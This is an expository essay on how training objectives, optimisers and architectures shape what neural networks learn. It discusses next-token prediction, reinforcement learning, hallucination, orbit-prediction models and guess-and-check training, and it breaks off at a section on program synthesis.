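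Suppose the next word after a certain phrase is "tea" 70 per cent of the time and "coffee" 30 per cent. Three models might behave as follows.

| Probability of "tea" | Probability of "coffee" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.765 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities. If q is the probability it gives to "tea", the slope of the loss is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = 0.7. The loss there is still 0.611, and no model can do better because the text itself is unpredictable. The third model is so overconfident that its loss is higher than that of the first, which gives both words the same probability.

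The minimum of the loss determines what a model should output for every context in the training data, but not how the model computes it. For example, a training text might contain every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and no other sums. One program could look up each answer in a table with 10,000 entries, and another could add the digits from right to left and carry. Both give the right answer a probability of 1, so both have the lowest possible loss, but only the second can correctly continue "417 + 385 =".

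Real models do not reach the minimum loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that matching the distribution of the training text exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. Real networks can therefore vary even more, because two with the same average loss can also differ in which tokens they predict badly.

### How later training changes the problem

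A model that has only had pretraining makes a poor assistant. In an example from *Seven Perspectives on LLMs*, such a model treats a question about a capital city as part of a quiz and continues the quiz. Developers therefore train the model further, usually in three stages.

Supervised fine-tuning changes the training data to example conversations, with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. The loss is still cross-entropy, but it is computed only on the assistant's words.

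Reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the scoring too. People repeatedly choose the better of two responses, and a second network learns from these choices to predict how highly people would rate a response. The language model then writes many responses, and training makes the ones the second network rates highly more probable. Reasoning training, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024, also uses reinforcement learning. The model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and the reward typically depends on whether the answer is correct. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this as a move towards maximising reward instead of only minimising prediction error.

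To see what difference this makes, suppose that the raters like "tea" and dislike "coffee", so that one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. The average reward is then

J = q·1 + (1 − q)·0 = q

which is highest at q = 1. Under cross-entropy the best value was 0.7. The output has the same form as before, a probability for each word, but the number no longer estimates how often "tea" comes next in text that people wrote. It only sets how often the model will write "tea".

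"It predicts the next token" accurately describes the loss in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but not in reinforcement learning. It also loosely describes the form of the output at every stage, but this is equally true of a model with random weights. Neither description specifies the method the model uses to produce its output. Similarly, a developer can train a model with rewards without the model learning to seek them.

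McCoy and colleagues left the later stages out of their analysis because pretraining takes up most of the training, and they conjectured that it shapes a model more than the later stages do. The LessWrong post also concedes that most of the computing power still goes into next-token prediction. But the length of a stage doesn't reliably indicate how much it influences the model. Fine-tuning is short, yet it turns a program that continues the text of a quiz into one that answers questions.

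### Alexander's argument about levels

The journalist Kelsey Piper had also pointed out that language models get more than next-token training. Her commenters replied that the later stages were just extra layers on a machine that basically ran on next-token prediction. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that the commenters confuse levels of optimisation, and that the same levels exist in people.

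| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Evolution, which selects for survival and reproduction | Companies, which design models for profit |
| Learning process | Predicting the next sensation | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | A model of the world, and ordinary reasoning | Much the same, in Alexander's view |
| Low-level mechanism | Strange structures in nerve cells | Strange structures in activations |

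The second row relies on predictive coding, a neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its sensory input and correcting its errors. A child might learn to add partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Yet an adult doing arithmetic isn't thinking about the next sensation. Nor is the adult thinking about reproduction, although evolution selected human brains for it, and a monk can use his brain to choose celibacy. Alexander argues that next-token prediction shaped the model in the same way, but the model's "thoughts" need not be about which token is likely.

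Alexander admits that the comparison with evolution is "slightly off" because it matches reproduction, which belongs to the outer process in people, with next-token prediction, which belongs to the learning process in models. Reproduction would properly correspond to the AI company's profit, and next-token prediction to the prediction of sensations. He keeps the looser version because he thinks readers who have never heard of predictive coding will find it easier to follow.

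The slip does little harm to his main point. A process that selects for one result can produce a mechanism that works by quite different means, as the program that carries digits shows. This holds whichever levels we compare, and whether or not predictive coding is the right theory of the brain.

Alexander's positive claim is harder to support. He writes that the inside of a model "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours". But a world-model is only one way to predict text well, and a large enough table is another. We can't infer from the loss that a model's method is deep, any more than we can infer that it is shallow. Alexander offers one piece of evidence from inside a model, a finding by researchers at Anthropic about how Claude places line breaks in text. The mechanism is far more elaborate than looking up which token usually follows the last one, so it refutes the crudest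 picture of next-token prediction. But it is one mechanism for one narrow task, and we can infer little from it about how the model does anything else.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2023) gives several reasons to doubt that a model that learns from human text can only become as capable as the people who wrote it. Some people infer this limit from the training problem. One of the reasons uses a list of products of two primes, each followed by its prime factors. A person can write "10403, 101, 103" by picking 101 and 103 and multiplying them, but a model has to factor 10403 to predict what follows it, which is much harder than multiplying when the primes are large.

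Cross-entropy measures the difference. A model that can't factor and spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 possible primes has a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, at that position, while a model that can factor has a loss of zero. The loss would therefore keep falling as the model got better at factoring, even after it surpassed the person who wrote the list.

Much ordinary text has the same property. The results section of a scientific paper reports what the scientists observed, which they may not have foreseen. Predicting which mistake a person will make takes more than being equally prone to error. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) repeats an example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of doctors writing case histories of patients with a disease they do not understand. The doctors only have to record that a bat farmer came in with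 a cough and later had a fever, but a model would need something like a theory of the disease to predict the fever reliably.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that its title is about what GPTs are, while its examples are only about what they are trained to do. Others disputed his statement that the task GPTs are trained on is harder than being a human. They argued that being a human has no maximum score either, and that two tasks can be compared only once we say how well someone has to do each. Predicting text about as well as a typical person does may be fairly easy, but predicting it perfectly is impossible.

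Even with these objections, the training problem doesn't limit a model to the human level. But it doesn't guarantee that a model will reach that level, or come anywhere near the minimum of the loss. Yudkowsky himself said that GPT obviously would not succeed with primes of any significant size.

### Embers of Autoregression

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, compared training to evolution, as Alexander did, but for nearly the opposite purpose. Evolution left marks on people that remain even where the original purpose no longer applies. For example, we get back pain because our spines developed in animals that walked on four legs. They argued that next-word prediction (also called autoregression) should leave similar marks on language models, and that we can work out in advance where to look for them.

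Their test case was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. To decode a message, a model must find the output that is most probable given the input. By Bayes' rule, that is the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor is the probability that this output would produce this coded message, and the second is how common the output is as a piece of text. For a cipher, the first factor should be 1 for the correct message and 0 for every other, so the second shouldn't matter. But suppose a network has learned the cipher imperfectly and in effect uses 0.9 for the correct message and 0.01 for a wrong one. If the wrong message is 1,000 times more common as text, multiplying the factors gives it a relative score of 10, against 0.9 for the correct message, so the rule favors the wrong message. McCoy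 and colleagues presented the rule as an analysis of the problem, at Marr's computational level, and did not claim that models compute these two factors. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies the rule the same way.

From this they predicted that models would do worse when the right answer was improbable text. They also expected models to do worse on rare tasks than on equally simple common ones, because the training text contains fewer examples of the rare tasks. To test the first prediction, they took 100 sentences from a news site and made two less probable versions of each. For "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", the first version was "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and the second put the words of the first in a scrambled order. To test the second prediction, they counted how often different versions of a task occur in a large collection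 of web text.

The results for GPT-4, one of the strongest models of 2023, fitted both predictions.

| Task | Easier condition | Accuracy | Harder condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Probable sentence | 51% | Improbable word sequence | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probable sentence | 97% | Improbable word sequence | 53% |
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 (common) | 76% | Shift of 2 (rare) | 2% |
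| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Apply a linear function | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |

The first linear function is common because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The failures were also of the expected kind. Given a message encoded with a shift of 12 that should have decoded to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

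Sorting provided a useful control because alphabetical order was about 150 times as common as reverse alphabetical order in the web text, while ascending and descending order were about equally common for numbers. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally accurately in both orders, at 82 and 80 per cent. But it did better on ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 was by far the most common in the web text. McCoy and colleagues suggested that GPT-4's training data, which they could not examine, might contain a different mix of documents.

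These experiments are good evidence that the training problem shapes behaviour, but weaker evidence about which part of it is responsible. A network that has seen few examples of a task will usually do it badly whatever loss it was trained with, so poor performance on rare tasks may be due more to the data than to next-word prediction. Separating the two would require training a similar network on the same text with a different loss. McCoy and colleagues also claim only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do the harder ones.

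In their 2024 journal article, they found the same pattern in Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1, for which the training problem had changed. They reported that it was much better than earlier models, especially on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 3 per cent for GPT-4. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable. On a harder sorting task, in which every word began with "i", o1 was again less accurate in reverse order than in alphabetical order. Even where accuracy was the same, it sometimes wrote a longer chain of thought for the rare version of a task.

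The traces of pretraining had become fainter but had not disappeared, as one would expect if both stages of training matter. McCoy and colleagues concluded that a full analysis has to include every kind of optimisation a model has gone through.

Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small open models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. No shift was more plausible than any other, yet each model clearly preferred some shifts, and the preferences differed between models. All three had learned to predict text, so that description can't explain the differences, which must come from their particular data, architectures and training runs. Cheng and colleagues add that the inferred preferences summarise a model's behaviour and are not an object stored inside it.

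### Why models invent birthdays

The training problem can also explain why models confidently state falsehoods, or hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute hallucination partly to pretraining and partly to what comes after it.

The part about pretraining starts from calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 30 per cent. Cross-entropy pushes a language model towards something similar. For all the statements to which the model gives more than a certain probability, let δ be the difference between how often they occur in the model's output and in the training text. Suppose we multiply the probabilities of these statements by a common factor, then rescale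 all probabilities so that they sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues showed that δ is the size of the slope of the loss with respect to this factor at 1. If δ isn't close to zero, a simple adjustment would lower the loss, so training should already have made it.

Calibration causes errors when facts follow no pattern. Suppose that a fifth of the training examples about birthdays concern people who appear only once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, this is also an estimate of how often the next example would concern someone who hasn't appeared at all. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for statements it has never seen, and it has no way to tell the one true date from the 364 false ones. If the training examples are all true and N is their number, the error rate is, with at least 99 per cent probability, no lower than

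s − 2/364 − (35 + 6·ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of examples that appear only once. With s = 0.2, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, at least 18 per cent of the model's answers will be wrong.

The proof doesn't depend on transformers or on producing one word at a time, which Kalai and colleagues remark every human speaker does too. An invented birthday is therefore no evidence that a model works like autocomplete, since any model that fitted the same distribution equally well would make such errors. A model that always said "I don't know" would make none, but would be terrible at predicting text.

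This argument involves truth only because it assumes that the training text contains no falsehoods. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, has no independent notion of truth. In that version, a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one. The mathematics describes how often a model produces statements that are not in its training data, and for birthdays such statements are nearly always wrong.

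Reinforcement learning changes the loss, so training no longer favours calibration. In OpenAI's own tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less well calibrated after it, as the tea and coffee example would suggest. Hallucination persists for another reason, according to Kalai and colleagues. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined were scored this way. They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence level stated in the question. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 80 per cent sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2·9 = −1 if it answers, compared with zero if it says "I don't know".

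This analysis predicts an error rate and which facts the errors will concern, without examining any network's internals. It doesn't show how a network stores the birthdays it has learned.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

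They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

Next, they trained the network a little further, on a few examples of a different quantity, and looked at how it generalised. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have adapted easily to any quantity that depends on the planets' masses, positions and velocities, but it did not. It made similar predictions for systems in very different states and different predictions for systems in very similar states.

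Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all of them were nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. As a check, they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search recovered Newton's law all five times. Training the network on systems with just two bodies of similar mass did not help.

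Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why good prediction may not require the full structure. A transformer trained on records of games chose a legal move 99.9 per cent of the time. Similar networks, trained further to reconstruct the board, often got it wrong, but the boards they produced still had the right legal moves. Two boards with the same legal moves can call for the same prediction, so the loss at that point does little to train a network to distinguish them. But later moves may depend on the difference, so distinguishing the boards may still reduce the loss later in the game.

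The Othello results also show how hard this kind of test is to interpret. On one measure, whether a network treats different boards differently, the trained transformer did worse than one that started from random weights, scoring 0.62 against 0.84. Yet the trained network was far better at learning to say which player had more pieces, with 96 per cent accuracy against 75. Vafa and colleagues found that, across several architectures, networks with better overall scores tended to adapt better, but the measure misses something useful that the trained transformer had learned.

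A second limitation is that the test compares a network with a theory the researchers choose. It can show that a network doesn't generalise as Newton's law would require, but not how the network predicts orbits instead. Vafa and colleagues also tried a small version of the test on three commercial models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), and most of the predicted forces were poor. The researchers gave the models only 10 known values for each solar system and didn't tell them that the values were forces.

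Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the problem was how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring intervals are no more related than those for distant ones, so the network has to learn from examples which positions are close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues examined the published weights and found that the network had learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a position from its vector had an R² of 0.86, too imprecise to give the reliable distances a network needs to compute gravity.

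They trained new transformers on the coordinates themselves, with some random noise added to the earlier positions so that small errors would not build up. These networks learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get Newton's forces, they had to limit how far back the network could look. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives approximately

next position = 2·(current position) − (previous position) + acceleration·Δt²

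so two positions are enough if the network can work out the acceleration, which depends on the force. With a long history, a network can fit an ellipse to all the earlier points and continue the curve. With only the most recent positions, it developed representations of the force.

This reply shows that learning to predict doesn't rule out learning Newton's law. It also shows that the task alone determines little about what a network learns. Networks trained to predict a planet's next position learned either a Keplerian or a Newtonian model, depending on how many past positions they could use.

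## What can be concluded from the training algorithm

When a training problem allows several solutions, the training algorithm determines which one a network reaches. Two common claims about neural networks are really about the training algorithm. One is that a network is "only curve fitting". The other is that we understand gradient descent, so we understand the network.

Curve fitting means adjusting the numbers in a formula until it matches some data. This describes pretraining, where the data are texts and the formula is the transformer. It describes reinforcement learning less well, because there is no set of correct outputs to match. A lookup table and a program that adds can fit the same sums equally well, so describing training as "only curve fitting" is no evidence that a network has memorised its examples.

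The claim about gradient descent starts from a true premise. The update rule takes up one line:

new weights = old weights − η · (slope of the loss)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps. To understand the network, we would also have to know where the rule leads after thousands or millions of steps.

### Three ways to fit one example

Suppose a model has two weights and computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its training data are a single example, the input (1, 1) with the correct output 2. Any pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits, so the solutions form a whole line. The loss is

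L = ½ · (w₁ + w₂ − 2)²

and its slope is w₁ + w₂ − 2 for both weights. Each step of gradient descent therefore changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value.

Starting from (0, 0) with η = 0.25, both weights rise by 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and approach (1, 1). Starting from (3, 0), both fall by 0.25, then 0.125, and approach (2.5, −0.5). A different method that starts from (0, 0) but adjusts only w₁ ends at (2, 0).

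| Method | Start | End | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 0) | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 3 |
| Adjust w₁ only | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

All three models have zero loss, and nothing in the training data favours one of their answers for (1, −1) over the others.

A training procedure's *implicit bias* is its tendency to reach some of the solutions that fit rather than others. In this example, gradient descent always ends at the fitting pair nearest to its starting point. From (0, 0), that is (1, 1), whose sum of squares, 2, is the smallest of any fitting pair. The sum for (2, 0) is 4. The bias is implicit because the loss contains no penalty for large weights.

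Here the update rule is enough to work out where training ends, because w₁ − w₂ never changes. Mathematicians have found similar results for some other simple cases, and *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) lists several. When gradient descent trains a model to separate two classes with a logistic loss, it tends towards a boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples. In networks without nonlinear units, it tends to find solutions made of few independent components. Nobody has a comparable result for large language models, so developers find out where training leads by running it.

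### Networks found by guessing

A large network can fit its training examples and still fail on new ones. Many researchers have credited the implicit bias of gradient descent with avoiding such solutions. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested this explanation by training networks without gradient descent.

Their guess-and-check method draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, and repeats this until the network classifies all the training images correctly. They used LeNet, a small image-recognition network, with over 10,000 weights. It had to tell apart two classes of handwritten digits or small photographs after seeing between 2 and 32 training images. More images would have made guessing impractical. Random answers would fit 16 images once in 65,536 attempts, and 32 images once in about 4.3 billion.

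The guessed networks were about as accurate on new images as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. Yet LeNet has weight settings that classify every training image correctly and get 10,000 test images wrong. Chiang and colleagues proposed the *volume hypothesis* to explain why guessing so rarely finds these settings. According to this hypothesis, weights that fit the training data and also work on new data take up far more space than weights that fit only the training data. If so, even a blind search will usually find a good solution, and the bias toward good solutions comes from the architecture.

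In slides for a talk on the work, Chiang and colleagues explained that they compared only networks with similar losses. They rescaled the weights first, because larger weights can lower the loss without changing any answer. Without sorting the networks this way, they wrote, SGD "would perform much much better". They also tried other gradient-free searches on larger training sets and again got similar accuracy, but acknowledged that these experiments didn't directly support the volume hypothesis.

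*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found that the starting weights had put SGD at a disadvantage to guess-and-check. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 are large for this network, so its outputs are large too. As soon as every training image is classified correctly, the loss and its slope are close to zero, and training practically stops. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying a whole layer by a positive number doesn't change which class gets the higher output.

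They repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks per condition, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

| Method | Starting or guessed weights | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | Between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| SGD | Between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | Scaled to suit the size of each layer, as is standard | 96.3% |

Tossing a coin would give about 50 per cent accuracy. Guessing does much better than that without gradient descent, so the architecture matters a lot, but properly initialised SGD does better still. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guessing. These networks already classified every training image correctly, yet further training made almost all of them more accurate on new images. The best solutions therefore seem to occupy only a small part of the space of solutions that fit the training data.

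Next, Peleg and Hein varied the size of the networks. They reasoned that if a change in size affects guessed and trained networks alike, the effect comes from the architecture, and if it affects only the trained ones, the effect comes from the optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into changes of the weights). Adding units to each layer improved the trained networks but barely affected the guessed ones. Adding layers made the guessed networks worse and the trained ones worse or no better. The pattern was similar for LeNet, for a plain feed-forward network and for a small version of ResNet.

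All these tasks had two classes and at most 32 training images, and Peleg and Hein do not conclude that extra layers are harmful in general. With plenty of data, deep networks generalise well. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) extends the comparison to more than two classes and up to 600 training images by estimating how common different kinds of solution are, instead of guessing until a guess succeeds. It suggests that whether the hypothesis holds may depend on the amount of data. In a simplified mathematical model, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) finds that guess-and-check generalises better as layers are added, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein observed in their small image tasks.

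*Neural Redshift* (2024) explains more specifically what the architecture contributes. Ordinary networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training data often works on new data too. Guessing still worked when the researchers replaced cross-entropy with squared error, but it stopped working when they used an architecture without this tendency toward simple functions.

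These experiments show that both the optimiser and the architecture contribute to the result on the small tasks that researchers have tested. How much each contributes depends on the starting weights, the size of the network and probably the amount of data.

### The same skull from two networks

Two networks can also give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations of them without a preset target.

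A small network generated each picture. It took a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre as inputs and produced a colour, so the finished picture shows the network's complete input-output behaviour. Each unit inside the network also has a value at every pixel, so a researcher can display it as a picture too.

One of the pictures was a skull, and Kumar and colleagues rewrote its network as an ordinary layered network that performed the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights, using SGD, to reproduce the skull. The two skulls look identical, but the units inside the networks differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patterns, and the two halves of the skull match only at the output.

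Changing a single weight makes the difference visible in the output. In the evolved network, changing one weight opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture in ways that don't correspond to any feature of a skull.

For example, suppose one network computes the absolute value |x| in a single unit and multiplies it by 1, and another computes relu(x) + relu(−x), with a separate unit for each side of zero. Their outputs agree for every x. If we change the first network's output weight from 1 to 2, it gives 2|x|, which is still symmetric. Making the same change to the weight on relu(x) in the second network gives 2x for positive x and −x for negative x. The symmetry is lost because this network computes the two sides separately.

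Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means that information about one thing, such as the shape shared by both halves of the skull, is split into disconnected pieces. "Entangled" means that features that should be independent affect each other. They attribute the difference to the order of learning. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, before anything that looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. SGD was used to fit the finished picture from the start.

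This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because Picbreeder differed from SGD in having human judges, no fixed target and networks that grew as they evolved. An earlier experiment suggests that the fixed target is responsible. When researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular pictures, the resulting networks were more bloated than the originals. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that the problem is almost certainly not exclusive to SGD.

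Another objection is that the trained network might be as orderly as the evolved one if we looked at suitable combinations of units instead of single units. Kumar and colleagues checked this by recombining the units statistically and by changing many weights at once in random directions. The trained network's skull image still lost its structure, while the evolved network's image still varied in meaningful ways. This is good evidence against the objection, though whether a variation is meaningful is a human judgement about pictures.

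It is much harder to tell whether the result applies to large models. A network trained to draw thousands of skulls might learn a single representation of symmetry, and Kumar and colleagues leave this possibility open. Their evidence from language models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. They infer that it used different mechanisms for the two questions. But a single mechanism could fail in the same way if it received less reliable inputs from the animal names. GPT-4 answered both questions correctly.

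Later work has narrowed the claim. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which AI models that can interpret pictures replaced human users. Changing the weights of a skull network from this version altered the picture fairly smoothly, but no weight neatly controlled the mouth or the eyes. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find solutions built from reusable parts if the number of layers and connections falls within a narrow range. So gradient descent doesn't always lead to a patchwork, and the architecture influences whether it does.

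### Changing the optimiser

Developers usually choose an optimiser for its speed. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should also consider what kind of solution the optimiser leads to.

In an experiment on forgetting, Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. They compared SGD, AdamW (a variant of Adam) and Shampoo, an optimiser that takes into account how changing one weight alters the slopes for others. They repeated the experiment ten times, each time using the same starting weights for all three optimisers. At the end, the networks trained with Shampoo were the most accurate across the three tasks, and their activations varied along fewer independent directions. Pascanu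 and colleagues suggest that a network that uses less of its capacity for one task has more left for the next.

In a related test, networks learned the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. A network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair, while one trained with Shampoo retained part of what it had learned about earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not remove the difference.

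An optimiser can also favour solutions in which most weights are close to zero. Pascanu and colleagues do this by multiplying each weight's update by a power of the weight's size, so that small weights change slowly. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (0.1, 0.01) and each update is multiplied by the weight itself. Both weights then grow by the same percentage at every step, so w₁ remains ten times as large as w₂, and training ends near (1.82, 0.18). Ordinary gradient descent from the same start keeps the difference between the weights at 0.09 and ends near (1.05, 0.96). Deleting w₂ would do little harm to the first solution but substantial harm to the second.

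These examples show that optimisers can change more than the speed of training. Pascanu and colleagues present them as illustrations, closer to thought experiments than to a tested method, and the forgetting experiments used tiny networks. Pascanu and colleagues also tuned each optimiser separately and used test performance to decide when to stop training, so the differences reflect the whole training recipe as well as the update rule.

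Pascanu and colleagues discuss the objection that a designer can often get the same effect by rewriting the model instead of the optimiser. For instance, the method for keeping small weights small began as a change to the model, which replaced each weight with a power of another number. They accept this, but reply that changing the optimiser may be easier, especially when a developer wants to train an existing model further and can't redesign it. The boundary between architecture and training algorithm therefore depends partly on how someone writes the system down, although each particular system still has a definite architecture and update rule.

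Another objection is that designers can't list in advance all the properties a good solution should have, so they should let the data decide. Pascanu and colleagues answer that every optimiser already has some bias, whether or not anyone chose it.

There is also evidence that different training recipes often lead to similar results. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They also cite findings that internal representations become more alike as models get larger and better. But recent work has found that this apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Two networks may have activations with similar overall geometry but differ in how easily they forget an old task.

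### What the theory of training predicts

Simon and colleagues call the emerging theory of training *learning mechanics*, by analogy with mechanics in physics. They first made the case for it in April 2026 and revised their paper in November. Most of the theory's successes concern quantities that summarise a whole network or training run.

One such quantity is the *sharpness* of the loss, which measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. For a single weight w with the loss ½λw², the sharpness is λ, and each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. If η is 0.1 and λ is 19, the factor is −0.9, so w changes sign at each step and shrinks towards zero. If λ is 21, the factor is −1.1 and w grows instead. The boundary between shrinking and growing is at λ = 2/η, which is 20 here. When researchers train real networks using all the data at every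 step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays there. Theorists can explain quantitatively why it stops rising, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

Theory can also predict the order in which some simplified networks learn. Suppose a network must learn the numbers 3 and 1, and represents each as the product of two equal weights. If u is one of these products and s is its target, u grows at the rate 2u(s − u). If both products start at 0.001, the product for 3 is halfway to its target at time 1.33, when the product for 1 has reached only 0.014. If each number were a single weight, both would be halfway at practically the same time. Simon and colleagues describe the same pattern in networks without nonlinear units, which learn the strongest relationships in the data first. Smaller initial weights and more layers both strengthen this bias.

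In a network with nonlinear units, the scale of the output can determine how much the internal features change during training. Simon and colleagues trained a network of 200 units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its units' weights grew and lined up with the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the weights hardly changed, although the loss still fell. Theorists call the first kind of training rich and the second lazy.

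| Subject | What researchers can predict | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss | Within a family of architectures, it falls as a power of computing power, data and network size | The exponents, without measuring them first |
| Learning rate | A good value for a large model, from tests on small ones | Why this works so well at practical sizes |
| Internal features | In some settings, whether training will change them much or little | Which features and mechanisms a large model will learn |

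The power laws in the first row are empirical. If the exponent were 0.1, ten times as much computing power would lower the loss by about a fifth. Such a curve is useful for planning a training run, but it describes only an average over a huge number of predictions, not how the network makes them.

Simon and colleagues expect this limit to remain. They write that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. There are exceptions for small tasks such as modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. Theorists have worked out how a particular method arises in networks that do this task, but no such theory exists for a language model's grammar or its knowledge of birthdays.

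*Quick Paper Review* (2026), a forum post about the paper, argues that even the practical successes are limited. The reviewer's main exception is the method for choosing learning rates, which they think engineers could also have found by experiment or from a very simple model. According to the reviewer, deep learning engineers say that this kind of academic theory has not been useful for large language models. The reviewer also objects to the paper's title, because a theory that does not try to recover the algorithm of any particular network would cover only part of deep learning.

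Simon and colleagues anticipated some of this, replying that explaining language models from first principles will take a long time and that partial theories can be useful before then. A commenter on the review concluded instead that the missing complexity must be in the data. The reviewer answered that a rock can't generalise from any amount of data, so the learning procedure must also be part of the explanation. Both points fit the experiments with guessed and trained networks, in which the same 16 images led to different accuracy under different procedures.

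### Training as a search for simple programs

Some researchers think training can be described more generally as a form of program synthesis, which means searching for a program that reproduces given examples. The search would have to favour simple programs, since a table of past answers also reproduces the examples.

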